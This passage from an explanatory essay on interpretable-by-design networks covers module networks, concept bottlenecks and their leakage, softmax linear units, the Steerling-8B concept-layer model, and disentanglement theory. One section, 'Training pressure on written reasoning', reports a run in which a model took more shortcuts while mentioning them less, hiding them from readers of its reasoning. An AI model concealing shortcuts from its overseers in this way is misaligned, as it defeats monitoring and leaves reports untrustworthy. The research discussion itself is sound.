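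The flexible `count` module could do this because it received a description of each box's contents as well as the probabilities from the previous module. The researchers tried two replacements that have no access to the image. One adds up the probabilities and has no weights to train, so it counts an object twice if two boxes overlap, and it counts 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object that isn't there. The other has fewer than 300 parameters and learns to discount overlapping and unlikely boxes.

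They also changed what `find` and `filter` receive. In a transformer, the activations for one word already contain information about its neighbours, so a module that should look for llamas may in effect look for "eating llamas" and find none. To prevent this, they blanked out the other words. They also trained `find` and `filter` beforehand on a different set of pictures with labelled boxes.

| Network | Correct answers | Module score (at most 0.89) |
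|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible `count` | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| `count` adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| `count` with under 300 parameters | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, other words blanked out | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, `find` and `filter` trained beforehand | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The best version reached about half of the possible score and was 2.5 points less accurate than the flexible one. Its modules still did badly on rare objects, with an average score of 0.05 for finding safety pins, compared with 0.71 for dogs.

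A second test used written passages and questions that need counting, sorting or arithmetic. People marked the right parts of the passage for 215 questions, and the modules were scored on how closely their choices matched those marks, with lower scores being better. Adding labels for the outputs of some modules during training improved this score from 11.2 to 6.5 without reducing the quality of the answers, which rose slightly from 65.3 to 65.7 out of 100. Leaving out the modules for sorting and comparing worsened the score to 8.4. Without them, for example, `find` has to pick the longest touchdown by itself, when it is meant to pick all the touchdowns.

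Some questions didn't fit any program, so the researchers also tried a module that reads the answer straight from the passage. In networks that had to learn their programs without examples, this module raised answer quality from 60.8 to 63.5. But the other modules' score, where lower is better, worsened from 6.9 to 9.5, partly because they learn nothing from questions that bypass them.

The evidence is mixed on whether faithful modules cope better with new combinations of steps. On text, a network trained on questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums scored 32.3 without labels for its modules' outputs and 78.3 with them. On pictures, the least faithful network tended to generalise best.

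Gao and colleagues' survey of language models that are interpretable by design describes a shift from rigid structures defined by people to sparse ones learned from data, such as mixtures of experts. A learned router avoids the mismatch between a module's name and its function mainly because its experts have no names when training begins.

### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck puts the names on quantities. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea that ordinary networks had overtaken in accuracy. Their models have two stages. The first, g, turns an input x into a list of concept scores, such as "black wings" or "bone spurs". The second, f, turns those scores into the answer and receives nothing else. To build one, a designer resizes a layer of an existing network so that it has one unit per concept, and adds a second loss:

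total loss = answer loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

The answer loss measures the error in f(g(x)). The concept losses, weighted by λ, compare each concept score with a label supplied by a person.

In joint training, both stages learn together from this total. In sequential training, g learns from the concept labels alone, and then f learns to predict the answer from g's scores. In independent training, f learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels and receives g's imperfect scores only when the model is in use. The true labels are often plain yes-or-no values, so an independently trained f cannot learn what a score of 0.73 might mean beyond "yes".

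Koh and colleagues tested networks on two tasks. In the first, the network graded arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays by first predicting ten clinical concepts that radiologists use. In the second, it identified 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs by first predicting 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

| Training | Typical error in the knee grade | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
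| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not make predictions worse, and a sequentially trained bottleneck model did about as well with a quarter of the data as the ordinary network did with all of it. On the birds, the bottleneck raised the error rate by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by 6.5 with independent training.

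Naming the concepts in advance also made them easier to read from the network. When Koh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover the bird attributes from the ordinary network's activations, the classifiers were wrong about 9% of the time, compared with about 3% for the bottlenecks' own scores. The bottlenecks also relied less on the background. When the researchers pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing, the ordinary network got the species wrong 63% of the time and the bottleneck models 48% to 50%.

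The main attraction is that a person can correct a concept and see the answer change. Replacing just two concept scores with the radiologists' values cut the typical error in the knee grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independent model did best, as expected, since its second stage had learned from such values. Joint training was riskier, as correcting the concepts made the predictions slightly worse on the X-rays when λ was 0.01.

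### How a wing-colour score can carry a species

A correction that makes an answer worse suggests that the scores held something besides the concepts. Suppose two species both have brown wings, and the first stage gives photographs of one species a "brown wings" score of 0.73 and photographs of the other 0.71. Both scores mean "probably brown", so a person who checks the concept finds nothing wrong. But the second stage can compute

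1,000 × (score − 0.72)

which is +10 for the first species and −10 for the second. If it treats this as the logarithm of the odds, it's almost certain which species it has, though the wings are the same colour.

The concept loss does little to stop a network from encoding the species in the exact values of its concept scores. Lowering the score for a correct "yes" from 0.73 to 0.71 raises the concept loss from 0.31 to 0.34. Koh and colleagues set λ, the weight on the concept loss, to 0.01 for the birds, so this change adds only 0.0003 to the total loss. Using it to tell two equally likely species apart lowers the answer loss by up to 0.69. A score with two decimal places can take 50 values from 0.50 to 0.99, so two such scores have 2,500 combinations, more than enough to encode 200 species.

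*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the answer that the scores add once the yes-or-no concepts are known:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the answer, c the yes-or-no concepts, ĉ the scores, and H the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the example, knowing that the wings are brown leaves one bit of uncertainty about which of two species it is. The score removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit.

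Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, exposed leakage by limiting the bottleneck on the X-rays to one concept at a time, since a single clinical sign shouldn't be enough to grade a knee well. They compared the models with a predictor that received the radiologists' true value for the same concept. The table gives the typical error in the grade.

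| Model | First concept only | Tenth concept only | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With only the tenth concept, the joint model did almost as well as with all ten, and far better than the concept's true value alone would allow. Its single unit must therefore have carried a general estimate of how bad the knee was. The independent model stayed close to the true values, as it should if it uses the concept as labelled.

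Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image affects a score. For "wing pattern" the maps covered the whole bird, and for "leg colour" they didn't pick out the leg, even in independently trained models. They warned that the maps may be poorly suited to bottlenecks, but the labels could also explain this. Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same attributes, by majority vote, so a network could recognise a crow by its beak, score it for black wings without using the wings, and still match every training label.

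Leakage can also occur when the stages are trained one after the other. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a first stage to recognise handwritten fours and fives, then trained a second stage to decide from those two scores whether a digit was odd or even. They had removed every four and five from the data, so the correct answer for both concepts was always "no", and a predictor given only those answers would have had to guess. The second stage was still right 69% of the time.

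The first stage was never trained on the odd-or-even task. Its scores still depended on how much each digit looked like a four or a five, so they carried information about the digit's shape that the second stage could use. Random concepts with no meaning leaked information in the same way, and more of it leaked as the number of concepts grew.

Leakage also makes up for concepts missing from the list. In another of their tests, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the bottleneck had units for only two of them. Those two settle the answer when they agree, but half the time they disagree and the third decides. A model that uses only the two known concepts has to guess when it ranks a random "yes" against a random "no" and both cases are undecided. This happens for a quarter of such pairs, and half the guesses are right, so the best possible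 AUC is 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. The jointly trained model scored 0.999 because its two units also carried information about the third quantity, even though they were labelled as the other two.

### Side channels and repairs

Designers can add a side channel from the input to the second stage, which gives the missing information a legitimate path. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that predicting from the bottleneck alone can greatly reduce accuracy.

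Koh and colleagues had already warned that a side channel can leave a correction incomplete. Suppose a bird's score for a species is 2 points for red wings plus whatever the side channel adds, and the side channel also responds to the red pixels, adding 1.5. Correcting "red wings" to "no" removes the 2 points but leaves the 1.5, so the correction no longer shows what the model would predict without red wings.

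Mahinpei and colleagues also added a free third unit to their two-concept model, but it didn't consistently learn the missing third concept, and it sometimes held information about the other two. Some later designs train this kind of side channel against an opponent that learns to predict the named concepts from it, so that the channel learns to leave them out. Steerling-8B, a language model that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, combines named concepts with an unknown channel of this general type.

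Rounding every score to 0 or 1 destroys the code in the wing-colour example, but rounding becomes less effective as the list of concepts grows, because ten yes-or-no values already have 1,024 combinations. For unrounded scores, *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a straight boundary can separate the classes in an image representation with d numbers, a number of random concepts proportional to d is very likely to keep them separable. A long list of concepts can therefore pass on nearly everything, whatever the concepts are called. The paper proposes a tree of small bottlenecks, each with its own few concepts, so that random concepts would preserve the classes only if there were many of them at every branching point.

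Other researchers have added a penalty for leakage to the loss. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such a penalty reduced the leaked information about the answer by 30%, from 0.208 to 0.145, and roughly halved the error in the concept scores. Most of the leakage remained, which can easily happen when designers penalize leakage without setting a limit on it.

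Progress is hard to judge because leakage doesn't show up in accuracy. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that predict concepts and answers about equally well but leak different amounts. It measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied this measure to four designs. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and one that represents each concept by a list of numbers scored 0.098, though these figures come from a single training run. A third design scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A score near zero can therefore mean either that the concepts are clean or that the model doesn't use them.

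*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test in which researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels no longer revealed anything about the image or the answer, and then retrained the models. A bottleneck that passes only what its labels contain should then be useless for prediction. The paper's new design, which models how concepts depend on each other, showed no sign of leakage. A popular type of bottleneck model that doesn't need people to label the training images leaked strongly.

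### Readable units before a rescaling step

Designers can also try to make single units readable without naming them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the function inside the feed-forward layers of language models at the AI company Anthropic. Each unit's value is multiplied by its share in a softmax, a formula that turns a list of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1 and gives most of the total to the largest:

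SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

With four units, (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost the same, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature spread over many units therefore loses most of its strength, unlike a feature in a single unit. The researchers hoped this would lead training to give each important feature its own unit.

At first, models with the new function performed like ordinary ones that were 30% to 50% smaller, which is what the researchers expected if superposition improves performance. They then added layer normalisation after the function, and the loss in performance disappeared. From 10 million to about 50 billion parameters, the models did as well as ordinary ones 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

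To measure readability, the researchers read the passages where each unit was most active and took a minute or two to decide whether one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They didn't know which model a unit came from. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of units that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

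The normalisation step is also the weak point, because it can undo the new function's shrinking of spread-out features. For example, if a feature is spread over four of eight units, with values (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the new function shrinks each 1 to about 0.18. Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives +1 for the first four units and −1 for the rest, the same values it would have given without the shrinking. People read the activations before this step, where the feature looks faint, but the rest of the network receives it at full strength. The same kind of rescaling made some pruned circuits in sparse models look sufficient when they weren't.

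Elhage and colleagues showed that this holds in general. The softmax divides every unit by the same total, and normalisation cancels that common factor, so the division doesn't affect the model's output. They concluded that the design may make some features easier to interpret while hiding others, but they still thought it was a net gain.

They later became more pessimistic about the measurement too, because a unit's strongest activations can share one meaning while its weaker ones have others, especially after designers have optimised for readable strong activations. Anthropic's next major attempt, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), left the architecture unchanged and used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from an already trained one-layer model. Arora and colleagues have since found that ordinary units form an equally sparse basis, which has made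 units interesting again, this time without a special activation function.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

In 2026, Google found a similar pattern in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, rather than in the network's wiring. It analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, in which training acted directly on the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the words the model used, fell by 61%. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout.

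### What training can get around

A constraint controls what a network computes when its designers have removed every other way to get the same result. Even with more training, a `count` module that only adds up probabilities can't count a dog that `find` has missed, because it never receives the picture. Likewise, an independently trained second stage can't learn a code in the second decimal place, because its training labels don't contain one.

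Even then, people control only what a part receives, and its name may still not describe what it does. The network with the simplest `count` module had a module score of just 0.28. Labels for a part's own output address this problem directly, and they helped both the modules and the bottlenecks. But they constrain the part only as strongly as the loss enforces them, and only on the kinds of input that people labelled, so a value of 0.71 can still occur alongside one of 0.73.

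The softmax and the training pressure on written reasoning are much weaker constraints. Each acts on something that people look at, and the network could keep what the designers wanted to discourage by changing how it appears there. A designer can check for this by changing the readable part and seeing whether the answer changes as that part's name implies. This test is easy to run on a concept bottleneck, and on the X-rays, a joint model's answers got worse when people corrected its concepts.

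## Can named concepts be built into a large language model?

The concept bottleneck for birds used 112 labelled attributes. No such list covers everything people write about, and nobody could label a trillion words by hand. Madsen and colleagues had language models create the list and label the text, then trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to predict text partly through the resulting concepts. They work for Guide Labs, which sells this approach. They argue that the concepts reduce capability by a small, fixed amount, and that models built this way become easier to understand as they grow.

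### A list of concepts written by software

The researchers sampled 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code, and cut them into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 to 256 tokens. The language model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B wrote about 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk. The tags for a passage about the game Pokémon included "gaming", "shiny-mechanics" and "informational-guide". Removing duplicates left about 14 million tags.

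Software then sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" should end up together. Mistral scored each cluster for coherence. About 17,000 failed, and Mistral gave each of the rest a short name and a one-sentence description. Merging near-duplicates left more than 33,000 concepts, 38% of them in science and mathematics because of what the documents were about. The researchers added their own short lists of about 80 tones, 38 demographic references and 8 categories relevant to alignment.

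A much smaller model learned to assign the concepts to new text, and labelled 11 billion chunks. Its labels are rough. When Mistral rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how clearly each concept was present in its chunk, the concepts from the original tags averaged 3.50 and the small model's labels averaged 2.94.

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues also tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that are unusually common in text with that label. A word that makes up 0.2% of such text but 0.01% of all text scores 20, the ratio of the two percentages. Nine people saw only these words. They named each list and rated whether it formed a recognisable concept. They recognised a concept in 55% of cases, were unsure in 27% and saw mostly noise in 17%.

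Eight people then rated several names for 34 of the concepts, from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. Names written by Mistral averaged 3.98, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The name of a different concept with a similar meaning averaged 2.72, so the raters weren't simply approving any plausible name.

Madsen and colleagues say that this supports their naming procedure but doesn't validate every concept. The study also used only word lists, not the trained network. People can agree that a list deserves the name "academic publishing" and still be no better at predicting what Steerling-8B will write.

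### Splitting an output score

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts from a block of 64 blanks and fills them in, most confident first, where an ordinary model writes from left to right. Its 32 layers turn each position into a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model compares h directly with a list of weights W for each possible token to get that token's score. Guide Labs put a concept layer in between, which splits h into three parts:

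h = known + unknown + residual

The known part adds up the 33,732 named concepts. Each has an activation between 0 and 1, which depends on the text, and a direction of 4,096 numbers, which training sets once for all texts. The unknown part has the same form but uses 101,196 further concepts that nobody named. The residual is whatever remains. Since a score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, it splits the same way:

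score = known · W + unknown · W + residual · W

Suppose the model is filling the blank in "The striker scored a ___", and the candidate is "goal".

| Part | Activation | Effect at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concept "football" | 0.9 | +2.0 | +1.8 |
| Named concept "formal tone" | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Unknown concepts, together | | | +3.1 |
| Residual | | | +0.6 |
| Score for "goal" | | | 5.4 |

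Setting "football" to zero while holding the other parts fixed lowers the score by exactly 1.8, to 3.6. But the split would be just as exact if the concepts were meaningless. If every activation were zero, the residual would equal h and contribute the whole 5.4. Whether the split is informative therefore depends on what training puts into each part.

Three extra losses are meant to take care of that. The first compares the named concepts with the labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the software combines a concept's activations across the blanks in the chunk into the chance that it appears at least once. With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, this is

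1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.928

The annotator marks only concepts that are present and may miss some, but the loss treats every missing label as a "no".

The second loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the correct named concepts do not capture, which shrinks the residual. The third penalises the covariance between the known and unknown parts, to discourage the unknown part from repeating the known part. Covariance detects only linear relationships. For example, if one number is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and another is its square, their covariance is zero even though the first determines the second.

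The researchers also dropped the residual at random during training, at first 10% of the time and later 30%, so that the model couldn't depend on it too heavily. To limit leakage, they began by feeding the correct labels forward in place of the predicted activations, as in independent training. They reduced this to half the time during the main training run, and to zero by the end of a second, shorter run, because labels aren't available when the model is in use. From then on the network could again gain from leakage.

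Steerling-8B offers two other kinds of explanation. One estimates how much each word of the prompt mattered by comparing it with a blank, which the model saw constantly in training. The other retrieves training passages similar to the output. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model, says these passages "drove" the output, but the technical paper claims only similarity.

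### Turning a concept up or down

To turn a concept up, the software adds its direction to the hidden state in the later layers of the network. To turn one down, it subtracts the direction in those layers and also lowers the scores of the tokens that the concept makes more likely. It does not adjust the other tokens' scores this way, because plain subtraction would raise the scores of any that the concept makes less likely. For "academic and commercial publishing", these less likely tokens included "problem" and "breakpoints".

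At first, steering didn't work well. In the model from the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. They tested 72 concepts and had Mistral rate the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and, separately, for quality. Steering scored 1.07 for expression and 0.97 for quality, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. The harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low, was 1.02 for steering and 1.16 for prompting.

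The researchers then trained the model to respond to steering by adding a concept's direction in the middle of the network and rewarding the model for activating the concept and for writing words typical of it. Steering improved to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality, with a harmonic mean of 1.15, about as good as the prompt had been with the earlier model. Summing these directions at the network's last step was therefore not enough by itself to make them good controls. The exact sum also can't predict the full effect of steering, because a change in the middle of the network passes through several more layers before reaching that step.

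Guide Labs has also tried this on safety, in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026). The share of harmful prompts that got harmful answers fell from 80% to 29% when the software suppressed the concepts behind those answers or copied in the activations of the sentence "I cannot help with that". Copying in a refusal should produce refusals whatever the prompt, and all the test prompts were harmful, so the result doesn't show how well the method avoids refusing harmless ones. The company says it has only begun to test reliability.

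### Does the cost grow with size?

In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) compared three sizes of model with and without the concept layer and called the loss of capability a "fixed tax". The much larger 2026 study covers next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without concepts. For each of these four families, the researchers chose four compute budgets, trained several sizes of model at each budget, and fitted a curve through the lowest losses.

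With ten times the compute, the fitted loss falls by about 13% for the plain next-token model and about 15% for the one with the concept layer. For diffusion models, the figures are 11% and 15%. The penalty for adding the concept layer therefore doesn't grow with compute in these experiments, and seems to shrink. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the fixed size of the concept list, which makes up 89% of the parameters in a model whose main network has only 10 million, but about 4% in Steerling-8B, so the smallest models are at an unusual disadvantage.

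The comparison uses compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, although the paper describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude. The budgets for models with and without concepts overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰. Steerling-8B extends the range to 7.6 × 10²², but it has no counterpart without the concept layer. The conclusion that the penalty for adding concepts stays small at 8 billion parameters is therefore an extrapolation.

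The curve for diffusion models with concepts predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, giving 2.61 against an actual 2.72. A straight line on a logarithmic plot would have given 2.25. The curve's accuracy shows that people can plan such models from small runs, but it doesn't measure how the concepts affect loss. Taken literally, the same kind of fit implies that, with unlimited compute, diffusion models would reach a loss of 1.94 with concepts and 2.66 without them. The concept layer seems unlikely to help that much, and the 90% interval around 1.94 runs from about 0.14 to 2.47.

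The study also tracked four measures of interpretability, all of which improved with compute in both families. The table compares predictions from the smaller models with results for Steerling-8B after its second training run.

| Measure | Better if | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting concept labels | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between known and unknown parts | Lower | 2.16 | 1.55 |
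| Share of the score from known and unknown concepts | Higher | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's name and the tokens it favours, from 1 to 5 | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

Larger models mainly improved the first two, and more training text mainly improved the last. Ismail and colleagues had found in 2025, using a different measure, that concept detection stayed flat as models grew.

### What the finished model can do

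The main run used 1.2 trillion tokens. The researchers blanked out more of the text as training went on, following a schedule that had looked slightly better in a small model. About halfway through, the score on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, began to fall, and it lost about a quarter of its peak value. A second run on 150 billion tokens, with less blanking and more code and mathematics, raised the MMLU score from 29.8% to 46.4% and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14.0% to 44.4%.

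The table compares the result with other open models of similar size. The compute figures come from Madsen and colleagues and are approximate. Each base score is an average over seven benchmarks. The last column shows each model's average score after it was trained to follow instructions, over six benchmarks that only partly overlap with those seven.

| Model | Training compute | Base average | Instruction-tuned average |
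|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5× | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

The claim that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of its peers refers to their average score, which is 57.8 for the base models. Steerling-8B beats two of these peers and trails the best by almost 16 points. LLaDA, also a diffusion model, used only about twice the compute and scores 10 points higher than Steerling-8B. After instruction tuning, the gap to the average of the five remaining peers widens to 26%.

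These comparisons don't isolate the concepts' effect on performance either, because the models differ in their training text and methods. Some of Steerling-8B's deficit probably comes from the faulty schedule and the shortage of code and mathematics in its main run. Steerling-8B clearly needs far less extra compute than OpenAI's weight-sparse models, which need at least a hundred times as much as ordinary models, but it also constrains much less of the network.

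### How much do the named concepts explain?

The 0.876 in the table of measures suggests that concepts account for nearly 88% of a prediction, and the announcement from Guide Labs gives a similar figure of over 84%. Both count named and unknown concepts together. In the example, the named concepts contribute 1.7 to the score for "goal", the unknown ones 3.1 and the residual 0.6, so the measure is

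(1.7 + 3.1) ÷ 5.4 = 0.89

This figure would be the same if the named concepts contributed 0.1 and the unknown ones 4.7, so a reader can't tell from it how much of a prediction passes through named concepts.

The measure also ignores signs. If the named concepts contributed +10, the unknown ones −10 and the residual +1, the concepts would cancel out and the score would equal the residual, but the measure would be 20/21, or 95%.

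The 2025 design had no residual, so every prediction passed through the two sets of concepts. When the researchers later tried this in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with a residual, so they kept the residual. According to Guide Labs, removing it from the finished Steerling-8B made only a small difference on several benchmarks, so the unnamed concepts probably leave more of the model's predictions unexplained than the residual does. They outnumber the named concepts three to one, and someone has to work out afterwards what each one means.

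Even the named part describes only the last step. Suppose the model has to complete "17 + 25 =" and then "17 + 26 =". The concept "arithmetic" is probably active in both. Its direction is fixed, so if its activation is also the same, it adds the same amounts to the scores for "42" and "43" each time. It then can't explain why the model prefers 42 in one case and 43 in the other. That difference must come from other named concepts, the unknown concepts or the residual, or from small shifts in the activation of "arithmetic" that encode the answer, which would be leakage. In any case, the 32 layers below have already computed the sum, and the concept layer doesn't show how.

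Madsen and colleagues promise specific kinds of explanation and don't claim that people can understand the whole network. They also acknowledge that if a concept leaks, its contribution to the score is still numerically correct, but its name only partly describes what it represents. None of their four measures directly tests for leakage.

The measures have other weaknesses. An error of 0.002 in predicting labels is weak evidence, because a chunk has only about eight of the 33,732 possible labels. A model that gave every concept the same small probability without reading the text would score about 0.0023. Guide Labs reports better evidence in its announcement. The model ranks a concept that is present above one that is absent 96.2% of the time, which is far better than guessing. With over 33,000 absent concepts, though, a typical correct concept could still rank below more than a thousand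 wrong ones.

Mistral alone wrote the original tags, named the clusters, and later rated both the steering and the match between names and tokens, so a quirk in how it uses a term could go unnoticed at every stage. A rating of 3.77 falls between "partially" and "mostly" representing the concept. The overlap between the known and unknown parts rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction tuning, even though the loss penalizing it was still active.

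All these measurements come from Guide Labs. A post on the forum LessWrong, also called *Steerling-8B*, suggests that training a network to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do have a causal effect, since they are terms in the sum and changing one changes the score. But the concern about labels is still valid, because training can satisfy them while the useful information travels elsewhere. The company has released the model's weights, so others can check for this by looking for information in the named activations that their labels don't justify.

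### Other ways to build concepts in

Several earlier language models also have concepts on the path to the output, but those models are much smaller or cover fewer concepts. CB-LLM, which Gao and colleagues describe in their survey, combines named concepts with a side channel trained to exclude those concepts. Its creators asked ChatGPT to propose concepts for particular tasks, such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. A short list is easier to check than 33,000 entries, but it covers only one task.

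Codebook features, a method from 2024, doesn't require concepts to be named in advance. The network replaces each hidden state with a sum of a few vectors, called codes, from a learned codebook. Each code is either used or not, so it can't leak information through small differences in its value. People have to work out what each code means after training. According to the survey, the published tests used fairly small models and few tasks.

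Backpack language models, from 2023, give every word in the vocabulary several fixed sense vectors. To predict the next word, the network adds up the sense vectors of the words so far:

output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

The context-dependent part of the network can set only the weights α, which can't be negative. The vectors v don't depend on context, so people can study a word's senses once and apply what they learn to every sentence. But the part that sets the weights is still opaque, much like the layers beneath the concepts in Steerling-8B.

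PRISM (2026) builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. A reader can look up those examples instead of trusting a label.

Guide Labs specified more of its model by hand than the designers of codebook features or PRISM did. It fixed the list of named concepts, the position of the concept layer, and the rule that the layer's parts add up. Training determined each concept's direction, the meaning of the unknown concepts, and how the layers below compute which concepts to activate. The named concepts are mostly topics, so a reader can more easily learn that an answer draws on contract law than how the network reached its conclusion about the contract.

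## How much must designers know about the right structure in advance?

Guide Labs had to supply a list of named concepts because training on text doesn't produce one. Researchers who study disentangled representations have hoped to do without one. They assume that a few separate factors produce the data, such as the shape, size and position of an object in a picture, and they want a network trained only on the pictures to give each factor its own unit. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this is impossible without assumptions about both the network and the data.

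### Two factors that no picture can separate

Suppose a program draws balls that differ only in size, z₁, and brightness, z₂. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average, and they are independent and follow the Gaussian bell curve. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) e^(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so it stays the same if someone rotates the axes. A turn of 45 degrees gives two new quantities:

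u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Since u₁² + u₂² equals z₁² + z₂², the new quantities are also independent Gaussians. A ball that is one standard deviation larger and one standard deviation brighter than average has z = (1, 1) and u = (0, 1.41). If only its size increases by another standard deviation, z becomes (2, 1) and u becomes (0.71, 2.12), so both new quantities change.

A second program could pick u at random, convert it back to z and draw the same ball. The two programs produce the same pictures equally often, so nobody can tell which program made them, however many pictures there are. Network units that match z₁ and z₂ are disentangled if the first program made the pictures, but thoroughly mixed if the second did. Almost any other angle would work as well as 45 degrees, so there are infinitely many such programs. People would pick size and brightness because of what they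 already know about balls.

Rotation alone works only for Gaussians. If size and brightness are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the possible pairs fill a square, and a rotated square sticks out of the original one. A curved transformation can avoid this by stretching each number into a Gaussian, rotating the pair and squeezing the results back. For example, if size and brightness are both 0.84, stretching gives 1 and 1, rotating gives 0 and 1.41, and squeezing gives 0.5 and 0.92. The final numbers are again independent and evenly spread. Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such transformations exist for any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution.

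### Assumptions that settle the choice

An inductive bias is an assumption that makes a learner prefer some solutions to others. Locatello and colleagues conclude that designers must build such a bias into the model for training to settle on a particular solution. The bias must also fit the data, or the solution will be wrong. They think finding the right solution may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable bias can exploit.

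In 2021, for example, Horan and colleagues showed that a network can separate the factors without labels if the factors are sufficiently non-Gaussian and the mapping from factors to data is "locally isometric", which roughly means that equal small steps in the factors change the data by equal amounts. The curved transformation above breaks the second condition because it stretches some regions more than others. A rotation doesn't stretch anything, but it is a counterexample only when the factors are Gaussian, which the first condition excludes.

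The theorem also applies only when the network sees nothing except separate, unlabelled examples. The order of frames in a video, the chance to interact with objects, or the knowledge that two pictures share a factor can provide the missing information. Concept bottlenecks avoid the problem because people label the concepts.

Sparsity is also an inductive bias, and it can favour the wrong representation. If each factor is usually zero, a typical example is z = (1, 0), which a 45-degree rotation changes to (0.71, 0.71). The sum of absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41, so an L1 penalty on the activations favours the original factors. But if each factor is always either +1 or −1, like left or right and light or dark, the sum for the original factors is always 2. The same rotation makes one number 0 and the other 1.41 or −1.41, so the sum falls to 1.41 and the penalty favours the mixed version.

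### More than 12,000 networks

Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods on pictures whose factors they knew. They ran each of six methods on seven collections of images, including simple shapes and cars seen from different angles, with six penalty strengths and 50 random starts per strength. All the networks were variational autoencoders, which compress a picture into a few noisy numbers (ten here) and rebuild the picture from them. The methods mainly differed in how they encouraged those numbers to be independent.

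The penalties directly targeted correlations between the noisy numbers, and stronger penalties generally reduced them. But people who use such a network normally read the averages without the noise, and those generally became more correlated. One method avoided this by penalising correlations between the averages.

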